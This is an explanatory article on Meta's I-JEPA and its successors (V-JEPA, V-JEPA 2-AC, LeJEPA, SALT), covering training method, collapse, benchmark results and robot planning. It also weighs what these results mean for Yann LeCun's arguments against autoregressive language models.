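# I-JEPA and Yann LeCun's joint-embedding world-model program

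## What is I-JEPA, and how does it learn?

I-JEPA, short for Image-based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, is a neural network that learns to describe images without human labels. During training, it receives part of a photograph and predicts a numerical description of the missing parts. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), of Meta AI and partner universities, introduced it in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR. Meta AI announced the network that June in *I-JEPA* (2023), calling it the first AI model based on a key component of Yann LeCun's vision. LeCun, a co-author of the paper, was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

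LeCun (2022) had set out that vision a year earlier in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Most of the paper concerns a complete agent that would predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. I-JEPA tests one idea from it, that a machine should predict abstract descriptions of the world rather than raw sensory input. LeCun argues that much of the raw input is unpredictable and unimportant. No model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model that has to get every pixel right wastes capacity trying. In his example of a car approaching a fork in the road, a useful description would include the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the roadside trees.

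### Representations, patches and transformers

Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict one part of the data from another, so the correct answers are already in the data and nobody has to label it. With images, the goal is usually to train the encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. If training goes well, these numbers reflect what the picture shows. To check this, researchers freeze the encoder, train a small classifier called a probe on its output, and count how often the probe names the right object.

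I-JEPA's encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from the other patches. By the last layer, the representation of a patch that contains a dog's ear also depends on the rest of the dog. In the "Large" model, each patch's final list has 1,024 numbers.

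### Three ways to learn from unlabeled images

Assran and colleagues compare their method with two older families of methods. Invariance-based methods take two copies of the same photograph, each randomly cropped, rescaled and recolored, and train the encoder to give both nearly the same representation. The resulting encoders are good at recognizing objects, but the training relies on a human guess about which changes don't matter. That guess can be wrong for a given task, since classifying a picture requires ignoring different things than outlining each object in it. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a color change would be for sound.

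Generative methods hide part of an image and train a network to fill it in. The best known, the masked autoencoder (MAE), reconstructs the missing pixels. The assumption is that a network must learn what an image shows to fill in its pixels well. These methods need far less prior knowledge about images and carry over easily to other kinds of data. But their representations tend to capture less of an image's meaning, and users often have to retrain the whole encoder on labeled examples (fine-tuning) to get good results.

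A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also hides part of the data, but it predicts the representation of the hidden part. It needs no altered copies of the data and does not have to reproduce every detail. The method assumes that what can be predicted about one region from another is what is worth knowing.

Predicting representations instead of pixels makes possible a failure called collapse, and Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains why. Plain pixel reconstruction can't collapse because its target is fixed, so a network that gives the same output for every image scores badly. In invariance-based methods and JEPAs, the target is itself the output of a trainable encoder. The encoder can give every input the same representation, which makes prediction perfect but worthless.

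### One training step

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, forms a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

I-JEPA first samples four target blocks. Each is a rectangle that covers 15% to 20% of the image, or about 38 to 51 patches, with an aspect ratio between 0.75 and 1.5. A typical block might be six patches by seven. The blocks may overlap.

The program then samples one context block, a square that covers 85% to 100% of the image. This block would contain most of the patches whose representations the model must predict, so the program removes every patch that also lies in a target block. On average, about 64 patches remain, roughly a quarter of the image, in pieces spread across it. The context encoder processes only these patches and returns one representation for each.

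A second network, the target encoder, processes the entire image. The program then cuts the four blocks out of the encoder's output, and the model has to predict these representations. Because attention has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture, the representation of a patch of brown fur can reflect that it is part of a dog's back. If the program cut the blocks out of the image first, the target encoder would have to process each one without that context. Assran and colleagues trained the model both ways and probed it with 1% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 67.3% with targets cut from the output and 56.1% with targets cut from the input.

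The predictor, a narrower transformer, takes the context representations and one token for each patch in a target block. Each token is the same learned list of numbers plus a code for the patch's position, so it gives the predictor the patch's location but no information about its content. The predictor runs once for each of the four target blocks and returns a predicted representation for every patch in the block.

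The loss measures how far off the predictions are:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here M is the number of target blocks (four), B_i is the set of patches in block i, s_j is the target encoder's representation of patch j, and ŝ_j is the prediction. The formula adds up the squared differences between corresponding numbers in s_j and ŝ_j over all the patches in a block, then averages these sums over the blocks. The usual code differs slightly from this formula. As Colton (2025) describes in *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA*, it first rescales every target representation to a common mean and spread, and it uses a loss that gives large errors less weight than squaring does.

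Finally, the program updates the weights. Gradient descent, the standard method of nudging weights in the direction that lowers the loss, changes the context encoder and the predictor. It does not touch the target encoder, whose weights θ̄ follow the context encoder's weights θ as a moving average:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\bar{\theta} + (1-\tau)\theta$$

The two encoders start out identical. At first τ is 0.996, so each step moves the target encoder 0.4% of the way toward the context encoder. During training τ rises to 1, where the target encoder stops changing. After training, Assran and colleagues use the target encoder without the predictor, averaging its patch representations into a single representation of the whole image.

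### What holds off collapse

I-JEPA also relies on the moving average to prevent collapse. Gradient descent never changes the target encoder directly, so no update pushes it to make its output easier to predict. The context encoder and the predictor must instead learn to match a target that changes slowly. Assran and colleagues found the moving average essential, as others had for earlier joint-embedding methods.

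Yet the loss doesn't rule out collapse, because it would still be zero if both encoders gave every patch the same representation. The defense against collapse comes from the training dynamics, and researchers have only partly explained why it works. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. When gradients flowed into both sides of the comparison, the representations of different labels drifted together, and accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept shrinking. Blocking the gradient on the target side kept them apart. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues analyzed JEPAs near the collapsed state and found two opposing effects, one that makes differences between representations grow and one that makes them decay. In their account, the moving average, the share of the input masked and the predictor's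 design all help by shifting the balance toward growth.

In *GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering work, JEPA training often collapsed when it relied on the moving average alone, although the best-scoring JEPA model was trained that way.

In 2022, LeCun had recommended including an explicit term in the loss to keep representations informative. His main example was VICReg, which forces each number in the representation to vary across images and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another. I-JEPA has no such term, so it tests his idea about what to predict but not his preferred way of training for it. Several later JEPAs have returned to explicit terms of this kind.

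### Two tests of the design

Assran and colleagues tested the central idea by training one model to predict representations and another to predict pixels, both with a Large encoder. They then fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier) to each model using 1% of the ImageNet labels, or 12 to 13 images per category. The model that predicted representations scored 66.9%, compared with 40.7% for the pixel model, even though the pixel model had trained for 800 passes over the data rather than 500.

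That large gap supports LeCun's idea, with two qualifications. First, a linear probe measures only the information that a very simple classifier can use. When each method was scored by the better of a linear probe and fine-tuning, MAE reached 67.1% and I-JEPA 69.4%, with the same size of encoder and the same 1% of labels. So training on pixels can produce an encoder that is nearly as useful after fine-tuning, but its information is harder for a simple classifier to use. Second, the two targets differ in more than their level of detail. A pixel target describes only its own patch, whereas the target encoder's output draws on the whole image. The 11 points lost by cutting the targets from the input suggest that some of the benefit comes from this wider context, not only from leaving out detail.

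The choice of what to hide mattered even more. The table compares I-JEPA's scheme, called multi-block masking, with three alternatives. All four runs used the smaller "Base" encoder and 300 passes over the data, again with a linear probe and 1% of the labels.

| Masking scheme | What the model predicts | Average share of image left as context | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-block | Four blocks, each 15–20% of the image | 25% | 54.2% |
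| Single block | One block, 60% of the image | 40% | 20.2% |
| Random | Scattered patches, 60% of the image | 40% | 17.6% |
| Quadrants | Three quarters of the image, from the fourth | 25% | 15.5% |

Scattered patches are probably too easy to predict, because a network can often fill in a missing square from its immediate neighbors without representing the object. The quadrant scheme has the opposite problem, since one corner of a photograph may contain little information about the other three.

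The multi-block scheme is also sensitive to its settings. With one target block instead of four, accuracy fell to 9.0%. It was 38.9% with target blocks covering 20% to 25% of the image, and 31.2% when the initial context block could be as small as 40% of the image. Assran and colleagues tried many settings for their own scheme but report only one for each rival, so the table probably overstates how much better multi-block masking is in principle.

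In *PhiJEPA*, Yamada and Tsai (2026) trained a simplified I-JEPA to predict one large square block and a few scattered patches from other scattered patches that make up a quarter of the image. It reached 72.1% accuracy with a linear probe on ImageNet. When they replaced the block with the same number of scattered patches, accuracy dropped to 50.2%. Hiding a large connected region therefore seems to be essential. Four blocks of a particular size are one way to do this, but a single block also worked well in this version.

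### What the predictor captures

To see what the predictions contain, Assran and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a separate image generator to turn the predictor's output back into pictures. They generated several pictures from each prediction, reasoning that anything the pictures shared must have come from the prediction and the rest was added by the generator. Object parts in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, stayed the same, while fine detail and background varied. This is roughly the division LeCun had hoped for, though the evidence is a handful of examples and not a measurement.

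Meta AI called the predictor "a primitive (and restricted) world-model". A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts how the state of the world will change, in particular after a given action. I-JEPA trains on still images, so it does not predict change over time. It also lacks the latent variable that LeCun's general design uses to handle uncertainty. The values of this extra input represent different possible outcomes, such as a car taking the left or the right fork. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that I-JEPA's position tokens serve a different purpose, since they specify only where to predict. The predictor gives a single answer for each position, and because it takes no action as input, a robot could not use it to compare possible moves.

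## How well have I-JEPA and its successors worked?

In 2023, I-JEPA outscored earlier encoders trained without altered copies of images, and it took much less computing power to train. Other image encoders have since overtaken it. LeCun's program now gets its stronger results from video, where its encoders have been among the best at recognizing motion, and from early attempts to use them to plan a robot's movements.

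### I-JEPA on still images

The usual test in 2023 was a linear probe trained with all of ImageNet's labels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports 79.3% accuracy for a "Huge" encoder with about 600 million weights. MAE, which reconstructs pixels, scored 77.2% at the same size. But iBOT, which learns partly by matching altered copies of an image, reached 81.0% with an encoder half as large. I-JEPA matched this, at 81.1%, only when the researchers doubled the width and height of the training images to 448 pixels.

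Linear probes on other tasks gave a more mixed picture:

| Task | I-JEPA (Huge) | MAE (Huge) | iBOT (Large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 87.5% | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| Types of scene (Places205) | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.4% |
| Species of plants and animals (iNaturalist 2018) | 47.6% | 32.9% | 57.3% |
| Counting objects (Clevr) | 86.7% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| Judging distance (Clevr) | 72.4% | 72.4% | 62.8% |

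iBOT led wherever the task was to name what a picture shows, and by almost ten points on iNaturalist. A still larger I-JEPA encoder, trained on the bigger ImageNet-22k collection, closed most of that gap with 55.3%. I-JEPA was much better than iBOT at judging distance, probably because an encoder that must give a picture and a crop of it the same representation learns to ignore size and position. MAE tied with I-JEPA on distance and beat it at counting, so pixel targets seem to teach something that I-JEPA's targets leave out.

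Training the Huge encoder took under 1,200 GPU hours, or less than three days on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. The researchers estimate that this is less than a tenth of the compute MAE needs for an encoder of that size. Their breakdown suggests a smaller reduction, closer to fivefold, because I-JEPA needed about a fifth as many training steps and each step took 7% longer. Even iBOT's small encoder took more than 2.5 times as long to train as I-JEPA's Huge one.

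The leading self-supervised image encoder is now DINOv3, also from Meta. Siméoni (2025) reports in *DINOv3* that it outperforms earlier encoders trained without labels, and those trained on loosely labeled images, on a wide range of tasks. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders on ultrasound scans, the original network has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.689 billion Instagram images. Meta then trained smaller networks to imitate it. DINOv3 was still the point of comparison in October 2026, when *CODI* (2026) improved on one of its training techniques. The gain was 1.2 to 2.9 points on a measure of how well an encoder labels each part of an image, though only with a small encoder.

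Like I-JEPA, the DINO encoders learn from the output of a teacher network instead of from pixels, but unlike I-JEPA, they also depend on cropped and altered copies of each image. Their success fits LeCun's preference for predicting representations, but it counts against I-JEPA's attempt to do without hand-chosen alterations. The comparison is uneven, though, because I-JEPA trained on far fewer images.

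### From images to video

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to video as V-JEPA. The model takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cuts it into patches that each span two frames. It hides the same regions in every frame, because otherwise the network could copy much of the missing content from a neighboring frame. On average, about 10% of the clip stays visible. The rest of the training works as in I-JEPA, including the moving average.

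The team trained V-JEPA on 2 million videos and tested the frozen encoder with an attentive probe, a small classifier that can learn which patches to use. The largest encoder scored 72.2% on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling everyday objects. The clips are labeled by motion rather than object, so a single frame is rarely enough to classify them. The same encoder scored 81.9% on Kinetics-400, where one frame is often enough to identify the action.

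In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) scaled the same method up to more than a million hours of video and an encoder with a billion weights. In the last phase of training, they also used longer clips at higher resolution. The best version scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2. With the same kind of probe, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored 50.7%, and InternVideo2, a video encoder trained mainly on video with text, scored 69.7%. On ImageNet, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, still behind the image encoders DINOv2, at 86.1%, and SigLIP2, which learns from captioned images, at 88.0%.

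Another test is closer to prediction in the everyday sense. The model receives a video of someone cooking that stops one second before the next action, and a probe predicts that action from thousands of combinations such as "wash sink". V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 on recall-at-5, the percentage of cases in which the right answer is among the top five predictions, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best, PlausiVL, which is built on a language model with 8 billion weights, scored 27.6. In this test V-JEPA 2's predictor contributes to the result, because the probe receives its predicted representation of the future frame along with the encoder's output. Accuracy falls when the gap is longer than a second.

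These scores partly reflect the choice of training videos. V-JEPA 2's training set included the training clips of Something-Something v2, without their labels, and the team selected YouTube scenes for their similarity to several benchmarks' training videos, including the kitchen videos. In the 2024 work, adding the Something-Something clips to a training set of Kinetics videos raised a Large encoder's score on Something-Something from 63.2% to 67.4%. Using these training videos is legitimate because the researchers kept the test videos out, but part of V-JEPA 2's lead over encoders trained on other data may come from the data.

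### Planning with a robot arm

Unlike I-JEPA's predictor, the one in V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned") takes an action as input. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from the public Droid dataset. The recordings included failures and had no task labels. For each frame, the predictor receives the encoder's representation, the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action, defined as the change in the gripper's state between that frame and the next. It learns to predict the next frame's representation. A second loss term trains it to predict two steps ahead from its own output, so that it learns to cope with its own errors.

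To use the model, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then repeats this loop:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into representations.
2. The planner draws hundreds of random candidate actions, or sequences of actions, from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the representation that should follow.
4. The planner keeps the candidates whose predictions lie closest to the goal, centers the distribution on them, and draws again. After several rounds, ten in the timed trials, it settles on the average.
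5. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts over.

The quantity that the planner minimizes is

$$E(a_1,\ldots,a_T) = \lVert P(a_1,\ldots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where z is the representation of the current image, s the state of the gripper, P the predicted representation after actions a_1 to a_T, and z_goal the representation of the goal image. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. No network has learned which action is right for a task. The system finds actions by search, as LeCun proposed in 2022, and a new goal image is enough to give it a new task.

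Replanning after every move makes up for some inaccuracy. In one reaching task, the action with the lowest E pointed in the right direction but was about half as long as the correct one. The arm still got within 4 centimeters of its goal in all three reaching tests.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that directly imitates recorded robot behavior. Octo had already learned from more than a million robot trajectories, and the team trained it further on Droid. The table gives success rates averaged across the two laboratories.

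| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The margin over Octo is large on most tasks that involve handling an object, but each task had only 20 trials, and the absolute success rates are modest. The box was hard to grasp because the gripper first had to open wide enough. Oddly, the arm did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it.

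The team also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, in one of the two laboratories. Cosmos can also be used for planning, but it predicts the result of an action by generating video. Choosing each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC on the same graphics card, so a pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions would take more than an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. The speed advantage is good evidence for predicting representations. The difference in success is harder to interpret, because the planner tried only 80 candidates per round with Cosmos and 800 with V-JEPA 2-AC, and nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before.

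People did much of the long-range planning. For pick-and-place, they supplied a picture of the gripper holding the object and another of the object near its destination, as well as the final goal. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead. Planning further is difficult because errors accumulate when the predictor builds on its own predictions, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. Camera position matters because the model has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" points for the arm, and the arm's base is often out of view.

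*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) improved the encoder. V-JEPA 2 computed its loss only on the hidden patches. The new version also computes it on the visible patches and at several intermediate layers of the encoder, so its representations contain more information about what is where in a scene. It also uses separate methods to divide images and videos into patches, a larger model and more data. With a real robot, the success rate for grasping was 20 percentage points higher than with V-JEPA 2-AC. Scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed, at 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and 40.8 on kitchen actions.

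Other groups have since built on the frozen V-JEPA encoders. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains the action predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a predictor of the future together with a network that produces the robot's actions. JEPAs remain a small part of research on world models. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 papers that built such models and counted five JEPAs and 63 that used diffusion, the technique behind most image and video generators. The survey concentrates on models that could replace simulators and leaves out pure representation learning, so it understates interest in JEPAs, but diffusion would probably still be more common if that work were included.

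### Replacing the moving average

The models up to this point rely on a moving average to prevent collapse, without a guarantee that it will. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces the moving average with a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that controls how the representations are distributed. LeCun had recommended this approach in 2022. The new regularizer, SIGReg, goes further than VICReg by specifying the whole distribution. The representations should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction.

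Balestriero and LeCun chose the isotropic Gaussian because they proved that, for a given total amount of variation, it minimizes the expected error across a broad family of tasks and probes. The shape matters because researchers training an encoder don't know which tasks people will use it for. If the representations vary a lot in some directions and little in others, a probe will do badly on tasks that depend on the directions with little variation.

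Checking the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg checks its shadows:

$$\text{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T(Z u_m)$$

Z holds the representations of a batch of images, and each u_m is a randomly chosen direction. Multiplying the two gives each image's position along that direction. T is a statistical test that measures how far these positions depart from a standard bell curve, and the formula averages the result over M directions. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies testing one direction at a time, because if the positions along every direction follow a bell curve, the representations as a whole are Gaussian. A collapsed encoder puts every image at the same point, which is far from a bell curve in every direction, so the penalty is large.

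With this term in the loss, LeJEPA needs no target encoder, moving average or blocking of gradients. One setting balances the two terms, and the loss tracks the quality of the representations, unlike I-JEPA's. So far, LeJEPA is simpler than I-JEPA but not more accurate. A Huge LeJEPA encoder scored 79% with a linear probe on ImageNet, about the same as I-JEPA two years earlier. LeJEPA also drops the predictor and pulls together the representations of related views of an image, which makes it similar to the invariance-based methods that I-JEPA was meant to improve on.

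*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) brought the predictor back and applied SIGReg to planning. It trains its encoder and action predictor together from raw pixels, with two loss terms, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC starts from a frozen encoder. The model has only 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics card. It represents each frame as 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a model of the same kind with a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

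Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It did worse than both of its main rivals on the simplest task, navigating between two rooms. The researchers suspect that such a simple world has too few independent features to fill the many-dimensional cloud that SIGReg requires. The model plans only over short horizons, and the researchers did not test it on a real robot.

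Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out conditions under which this kind of training must recover the true state of the world. They assume that a few hidden variables, such as positions and speeds, produce the images, and that each variable has a correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, from one view to the next. Any number in the representation can then be split into a part that depends on the hidden variables linearly, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to 1. Its correlation between the two views is

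$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \ldots \le \rho$$

Because ρ is less than 1, the sum is largest when only the linear part is nonzero. Training that makes the views agree therefore pushes the encoder to recover the hidden variables, up to a rotation. For suitable cost functions, a plan made in the representation is as good as one made with the hidden variables.

The proof requires the hidden variables to be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and simple additive noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. This is a strong restriction, since the position of a robot in a room with walls, for example, is not Gaussian. However, they show that the result degrades gradually when training meets its two objectives only approximately.

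Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) used SIGReg to train LeVJEPA, a video encoder that processes only 5% of the patches in each view. It matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation when both trained on the same small set of videos for the same number of passes. With equal computation, LeVJEPA scored higher on ImageNet (61.0% to 51.6%) but lower on Something-Something v2 (40.4% to 42.5%). Its weakness on motion is unsurprising because it compares crops that cover the same stretch of time, so its training never requires it to predict what happens next. Its largest training run reached 55.0% on Something-Something v2, far below the full V-JEPA 2, and Kuhn and colleagues leave open how the method behaves at the full model's scale.

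### SALT and the value of pixel prediction

In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Apple removed the moving average in a different way, with more awkward consequences for LeCun's argument. Their method, SALT, has two training stages. They first train a video encoder to reconstruct hidden pixels. Then they freeze it and use it as the target encoder for a second network, the student. As in V-JEPA, the student learns to predict the target encoder's representations of the hidden regions. Since these targets never change, the student cannot reduce its error by collapsing.

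When both methods trained on the same 3.6 million videos, the Large SALT student scored 74.9% on Something-Something v2 and V-JEPA 2 scored 68.2%. SALT also beat the published V-JEPA 2 encoders of the same size at standard resolution, although these had trained on about six times as many videos. With a billion weights, SALT scored 76.2% and V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, and SALT used about a third as much computation, including its teacher's training. V-JEPA 2's record of 77.3% came from longer clips at higher resolution.

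At ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues added a test of planning. They trained action predictors for a robot arm on top of the SALT and V-JEPA 2 encoders, then scored the actions chosen by a search like V-JEPA 2-AC's. At a billion weights, SALT succeeded in 89% of cases and V-JEPA 2 in 66%. V-JEPA 2 got slightly worse as its encoder grew, while the largest SALT encoder did best. Because the test scored chosen actions, these percentages are not comparable with those from the two laboratories.

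SALT undermines the strong claim that reconstructing pixels mostly fills a network with useless detail, because representations learned that way make better targets than V-JEPA 2's own. But SALT's student still predicts representations, and in the Apple experiments students beat teachers of the same or smaller size. The results therefore support the narrower claim that predicting representations is a better final step than predicting pixels, even when the representations come from a network that learned from pixels.

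Other comparisons also suggest that I-JEPA's early results made pixel training look weaker than it is. In those results, predicting representations beat predicting pixels by 26 points, with a linear probe and few labels. When Bardes and colleagues repeated the comparison on video with an attentive probe, predicting representations won by 73.7% to 68.6% on Kinetics-400 but only by 66.2% to 66.0% on Something-Something v2. After fine-tuning on Kinetics, the gap was 0.2 points. In the equal-computation test by Kuhn and colleagues, the pixel-based VideoMAEv2 beat V-JEPA 2 on ImageNet and Something-Something v2 but lost on Kinetics.

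Li and colleagues can't yet say what makes a good teacher. A Large teacher produced better students than bigger teachers did, even when the student had 2 billion weights. In their best run, the teacher trained for only 40,000 of the 240,000 steps. The type of data did matter, since the one student that failed to beat V-JEPA 2 had a teacher trained only on still images from ImageNet.

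## Do these models support LeCun's case against language models?

LeCun has made several arguments against language models, and the JEPA results bear directly on only one of them, that predicting tokens is a poor way to learn from video. JEPAs still plan too poorly to show that his alternative can do what language models can't. Meanwhile, systems built on language models have produced long, correct mathematical proofs, which his best-known argument seemed to rule out.

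Autoregressive language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They choose each token based on all the tokens before it. LeCun accepts that these models are useful, but he denies that making them larger will lead to human-level intelligence.

### Do errors compound?

The best-known argument is a short calculation. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, supposed that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

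$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors on half of all questions and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. The average is still 1%, yet the model gets about half of its 1,000-token answers right.

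The argument also assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that works through a problem before answering can write a wrong step and correct it later, so a mistaken token need not ruin the answer. An outside check helps even more. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has ten steps of 100 tokens each, and a program checks each step before the model goes on. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, each step takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens. If the program could check only the finished answer, the model would have to write all 1,000 tokens about 23,000 times on average. With a check after each step, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of exponentially.

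Formal mathematics provides such checks, and it has produced the clearest test of the argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). It is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). If every wrong line were fatal, even a 50% chance of getting through a proof that long would require an error rate below one in 25 million lines. It is much more likely that Claude wrote many wrong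 lines and that it or the checker caught them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objects that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone (Marcus 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). That is a good reason not to treat the result as proof of general intelligence. But the compounding argument is about whether a long output can stay correct, regardless of who chose the strategy.

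LeCun could reply that a language model combined with a checker is already the redesign he called for. But the language model still writes the proof one token at a time, so token-by-token generation does not by itself make long answers hopeless.

### Planning and search

LeCun's second argument is that language models don't plan. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he describes intelligent problem-solving as a search that needs one component to propose solutions and another to check them. A "pure" language model has no such search, since it never compares the results of different courses of action. He had also said in 2023 that these models spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question.

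He has since conceded part of this. He told Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he called a very primitive kind of search. He no longer counts these systems as pure language models. In a September 2026 keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, he described chain of thought, the extra text a model writes before its answer, as a way of making up for the lack of reasoning within each token. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces the keynote in an edited Chinese translation. Chain of thought also meets his objection about fixed computation, because a model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers at once.

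The word "pure" makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant. It is true of a model that answers in a single pass without checking anything, but people solving hard problems don't have to use a model that way. In 2023, LeCun said autoregressive models were bad at reasoning, planning, math and using tools such as calculators. By the keynote, he readily acknowledged that AI writes code and wins mathematical olympiads.

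Two parts of LeCun's argument hold up. He thinks a machine should search among abstract representations of the world rather than pieces of text. He also points out that automatic checks exist only for some problems. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, but for most other questions a person has to judge the answer. This would help explain why language models have advanced so far in mathematics and programming. A kitchen robot can't undo an action that breaks a cup, so a world model is supposed to predict the result before the robot moves.

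### Is I-JEPA a world model?

By LeCun's definition, I-JEPA is not a world model, because it predicts neither change over time nor the result of an action. He described a simpler kind of world model to Manyika that takes no action as input, but even that has to predict change, as astronomers do when they predict the motion of planets. In *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, O'Brien (2026) quotes LeCun complaining that "world model" is becoming a buzzword and defining it more strictly as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

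If the position token is treated as an action, I-JEPA could be called a world model, but only of looking around a static scene. The predictor would be estimating what a camera would see if it turned toward another part of the scene, and turning the camera changes nothing in the scene itself. I-JEPA's results are evidence about how to train an image encoder, and they can't show what language models lack.

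V-JEPA 2 comes closer because it learns from video. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version for robots, fits even the stricter definition, so it is the series' best test of LeCun's alternative. But Assran and colleagues describe it as autoregressive, and like a language model, it can build on its own errors.

Frequent outside correction also helps both kinds of model limit compounding errors. V-JEPA 2-AC is corrected by a new camera image after each action, much as a language model can be corrected by a proof checker. Compounding errors therefore give little reason to prefer a JEPA to a language model.

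V-JEPA 2-AC is distinctive because it searches over predicted results, which is the kind of planning LeCun wants. So far, though, the search covers only short movements.

### The narrower claim about the physical world

LeCun now bases his case mainly on AI's shortcomings in the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In the September keynote, he argued more specifically that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, however well the models do at mathematics and programming. He asked where the general-purpose household robots and fully self-driving cars were, given that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

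No mathematical proof can refute this claim. But in the same talk, LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to deal with new situations, and he dismissed solving a problem through prior training as following a recipe. Even though an expert guided Claude, it is hard to argue that Claude already had the recipe for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

The lack of capable household robots supports LeCun's view that something is missing, but it is not yet evidence for his proposed solution, because JEPAs have not produced such robots either.

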